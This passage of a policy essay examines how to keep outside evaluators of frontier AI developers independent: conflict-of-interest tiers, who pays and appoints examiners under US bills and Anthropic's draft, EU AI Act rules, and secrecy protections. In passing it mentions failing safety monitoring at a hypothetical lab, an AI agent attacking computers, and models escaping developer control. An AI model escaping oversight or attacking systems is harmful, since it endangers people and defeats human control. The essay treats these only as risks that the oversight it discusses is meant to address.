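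Evaluators could also have to wait before joining the developer they examined or one of its competitors. The wait would weaken a motive for bias and delay the transfer of Lab B's secrets. But if only the evaluator's contract imposes the wait, it may be hard to enforce in California, where much of the industry is based and state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job. Legislators could solve this by putting the waiting period in a statute.

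Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but the evaluators would decide everything else and state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. METR has worked under weaker terms, including a veto that Anthropic held but did not use.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication after seeing the findings. More companies might agree to take part with such a clause, but the public would then learn the results mainly when companies were happy with them. If a developer insists on the clause, evaluators should at least be free to announce when the developer has used it.

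An evaluator who fears a lawsuit has a private interest in writing a mild report. The developer could reduce that fear by promising not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The agreement would state when this protection ends, for example if the evaluator copies files unrelated to the review. It would also preserve the evaluator's right to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

An AI company might fear that an evaluator's notes will later help someone sue it. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. Evaluators can promise to warn the company of any demand for their notes and to ask a court to keep them confidential, but the court may refuse.

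### Who would appoint, pay and remove the examiners

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous AI models. The bills differ on who would test the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors had announced their plans in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations.

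Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would have no say over the examiners' jobs or pay. Federally employed evaluators would also be subject to existing federal ethics laws, including the criminal ban on working on matters that affect their own finances. Those laws do not generally cover employees of a private verification organisation, so the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would need their own conflict-of-interest rules to give the same protection.

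Hashim and colleagues compare the powers the bills would grant, but not who would choose, pay or dismiss the verification organisations. Those rules will largely determine how independent the organisations are. If Lab B can pick one from an approved list and replace it the next year, the organisation has the same reason to please Lab B as any auditor has to please its client. Lab B would have much less influence if the regulator assigned the organisation and paid it from a levy.

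Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which favours the companies on the question of payment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. That duty makes it harder to hide a serious finding, but an evaluator who wants to keep a client can still avoid reporting a risk by judging that it is not imminent.

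Dario Amodei has also promised that Anthropic will host outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that these evaluators would have "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic could redact security details, legally privileged material and commercial or third-party secrets, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. A legal requirement would stop a company from ending the examinations altogether, but it would protect a particular evaluator only if it also stopped the company from switching to a friendlier one.

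| Proposal | Who would examine the company | Whom the examiner would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The government, for appointment, pay and continued employment |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Independent verification organisations | Whoever has the power to choose, pay and replace them |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department for registration; the company for fees, if it pays |
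| Amodei's promise at Anthropic | An outside team inside the company | The company, for access |
| Industry self-regulatory organisation | The organisation's staff or contractors | Member companies, unless a government controls its funding and board |

Illinois has gone further than Congress by requiring audits, but its law, SB 315, requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party" to check compliance, so developers still choose their own auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry of assessors. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups ask for mandatory, independent audits against standards that the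 government sets.

An industry self-regulatory organisation would fall between government testing and private contracts. Brundage and colleagues point to FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers under the SEC, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. In both cases the industry contributes money and expertise, and a government agency supervises the results.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool money in an assessment fund, starting with contributions through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. An evaluator paid from the fund would not lose its income by annoying one company. But the developers might all prefer mild reports, and they could stop contributing, as the audit profession did when it refused to pay the Public Oversight Board for checks on auditors' independence.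 The fund would be safer if the law made contributions compulsory and people outside the industry chose the evaluators.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU has stricter rules for the experts who advise its regulators than for the evaluators that companies hire. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel whose members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The Commission can also appoint experts who meet the same criteria to evaluate a model on its behalf.

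The test covers any provider, including competitors, so the engineer's large holding in Lab A would be a problem even if the Commission wanted her to examine only Lab B. The law does not say exactly which past jobs or friendships count, so the Commission still has to decide how strict to be.

For companies, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". However, the company finds the evaluators itself, and Brundage and colleagues note that the requirement applies only if it can find qualified ones. That exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives a company an excuse not to search very hard, unless regulators ask which evaluators it approached and why it rejected them.

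### Forty investigators

The number of investigators available to an agency depends on which conflicts of interest disqualify someone. Suppose 40 people are qualified to investigate Lab B. Twelve own shares in Lab B, and eight more own shares in Lab A. Another six left one of the two companies within the past two years, and four more have close friends or relatives at one of them. If the agency excludes all 30, ten remain.

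The investigation would take one person 60 months, or ten people six months. Interviewing managers and writing conclusions account for 12 of the 60 months, and technical tests and records for the other 48.

Under a tiered rule, only the ten people without ties may lead the investigation, interview managers or decide what goes in the report. The agency admits the six people who left recently and the four with personal ties for technical work only, discloses their ties, and keeps them away from their old teams and their friends' work. People without ties repeat a randomly chosen fifth of that technical work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A looser version of the rule also admits the 20 shareholders on the same terms.

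| Rule | People available | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude everyone with a tie | 10 | 6 months |
| Admit recent leavers and people with personal ties to technical work | 20 | 3.3 months |
| Admit shareholders to technical work as well | 40 | 2.2 months |

The first ten extra people save 2.7 months, but the next 20 save only about 1.2 more. By then the ten people without ties limit the pace, because only they can do the interviews and repeat the checks. The shareholders also pose the greatest legal difficulty for a federal agency, which would usually need them to sell their shares or obtain waivers unless the holdings were small. The agency could reasonably use the middle rule and make exceptions for rare skills.

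Rare skills may well matter. If only three of the 40 experts understand how monitoring like Lab B's tends to fail, and all three own shares, the agency would lose expertise under the middle rule that extra time cannot replace. The agency could ask one of them to design a test without showing them Lab B's records. Someone without ties could then run the test, and Lab B could repeat it.

The ten people without ties may know the least about frontier AI, since most people learn about it by working for a developer. A lead who cannot follow the technical work may sign whatever the others write. Repeating a fifth of the tests will catch invented results, but it will not reveal a test that nobody thought to run. To reduce that risk, the lead could ask a former Lab A engineer and someone with friends at Lab B to list separately what they would examine. Each has reasons to include something the other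 would leave out. Their biases may not cancel out in a verdict, but combining their lists takes little work.

The engineer, who left Lab A a year ago and still owns its shares, would not lead the investigation under any of these rules. The middle rule would require her to sell her shares before joining the technical team. Even then, someone else would decide whether "needs love" was an admission that the monitoring was failing.

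### Would there be enough experts?

Companies could object that even a tiered rule keeps the most knowledgeable people out of the most important jobs. Such experts are in short supply. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for specialised organisations that evaluate frontier AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

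An investigation needs only a few leaders without ties to the industry, and the supply of such people can grow. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, to do audits. Many academics depend on companies for computing power, so an agency would have to ask about research support as well as shares. A body modelled on the PCAOB could also offer salaries above the normal government scale, which would make it easier to hire people who must sell their shares and put off their next job in industry.

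### Would investigations take too long?

Checking 40 people's finances and friendships after an incident would use up the weeks when evidence is freshest. Delay can also prevent oversight altogether. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposed framework that would let a developer release a model if the government's evaluators miss their deadline. Under such a rule, a company would benefit from disputes over who may do the evaluation, because they could make the evaluators miss the deadline.

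The agency can do most of this checking in advance. It could keep a list of approved investigators, record their ties to each developer, and ask them to report changes. If something went wrong at Lab B, the agency would need to check only for new ties and for personal connections to the people involved. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who already work inside a company can start sooner, because they know its systems and have already agreed on the terms of access.

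Some delay would remain, which could be dangerous in an emergency. If an AI agent were still attacking computers, for example, the agency could let people with ties help stop it immediately, and leave the less urgent question of whether its developer's managers were to blame to investigators who have no such ties.

### Could investigators leak secrets to rivals?

Lab B has a legitimate reason to worry that investigators from Lab A would see valuable methods and remember some of what they learned after the investigation ended. Charnock and colleagues recommend restricting evaluators to the systems they need, logging what they open and screening any material they take out. Companies already share secrets with small "clean teams" before a merger, and keep team members out of decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest.

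Charnock and colleagues argue that with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. This is a fair point about staff who accept a waiting period, but it is less reassuring about someone who owns shares in Lab A and could benefit from a leak without changing jobs. That is another reason to keep such people away from Lab B's records.

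Security rules can also protect a company from embarrassment. If Lab B could inspect every note and refuse any request by claiming that the information was a trade secret, it would control the investigation. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate reason, and they want an independent party to settle disputes quickly. A government agency could go further and demand the records, then leave real secrets out of the published report.

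### What if the government is biased?

Government examiners do not depend on a developer's fees, but the officials above them have their own interests. An administration may want American companies to stay ahead of China, need a company's models for the armed forces, or dislike a chief executive who has criticised it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials can be a developer's customer and its opponent at the same time. If those officials could also choose the examiners and block the company's next model, the company would have good reason to fear an unfair investigation.

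Anthropic's draft bill would limit that power. As Bot Mutiny describes it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A narrow rule makes it harder to use the power for political revenge, but also harder to act on a serious danger that nobody can yet prove is imminent. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft puts the company's business interests first and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

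Legislators could restrict officials' influence over the examiners without weakening the power to block a model. If the regulator drew examiners at random from an accredited pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat, neither Lab B nor a hostile official could pick them. The examiners could publish their factual findings before any official decided on a penalty. The official would have to explain the decision in writing and defend it in court if Lab B appealed. Officials could still favour one company by choosing whom to investigate, so legislators would also need to specify which incidents trigger an investigation at any developer.
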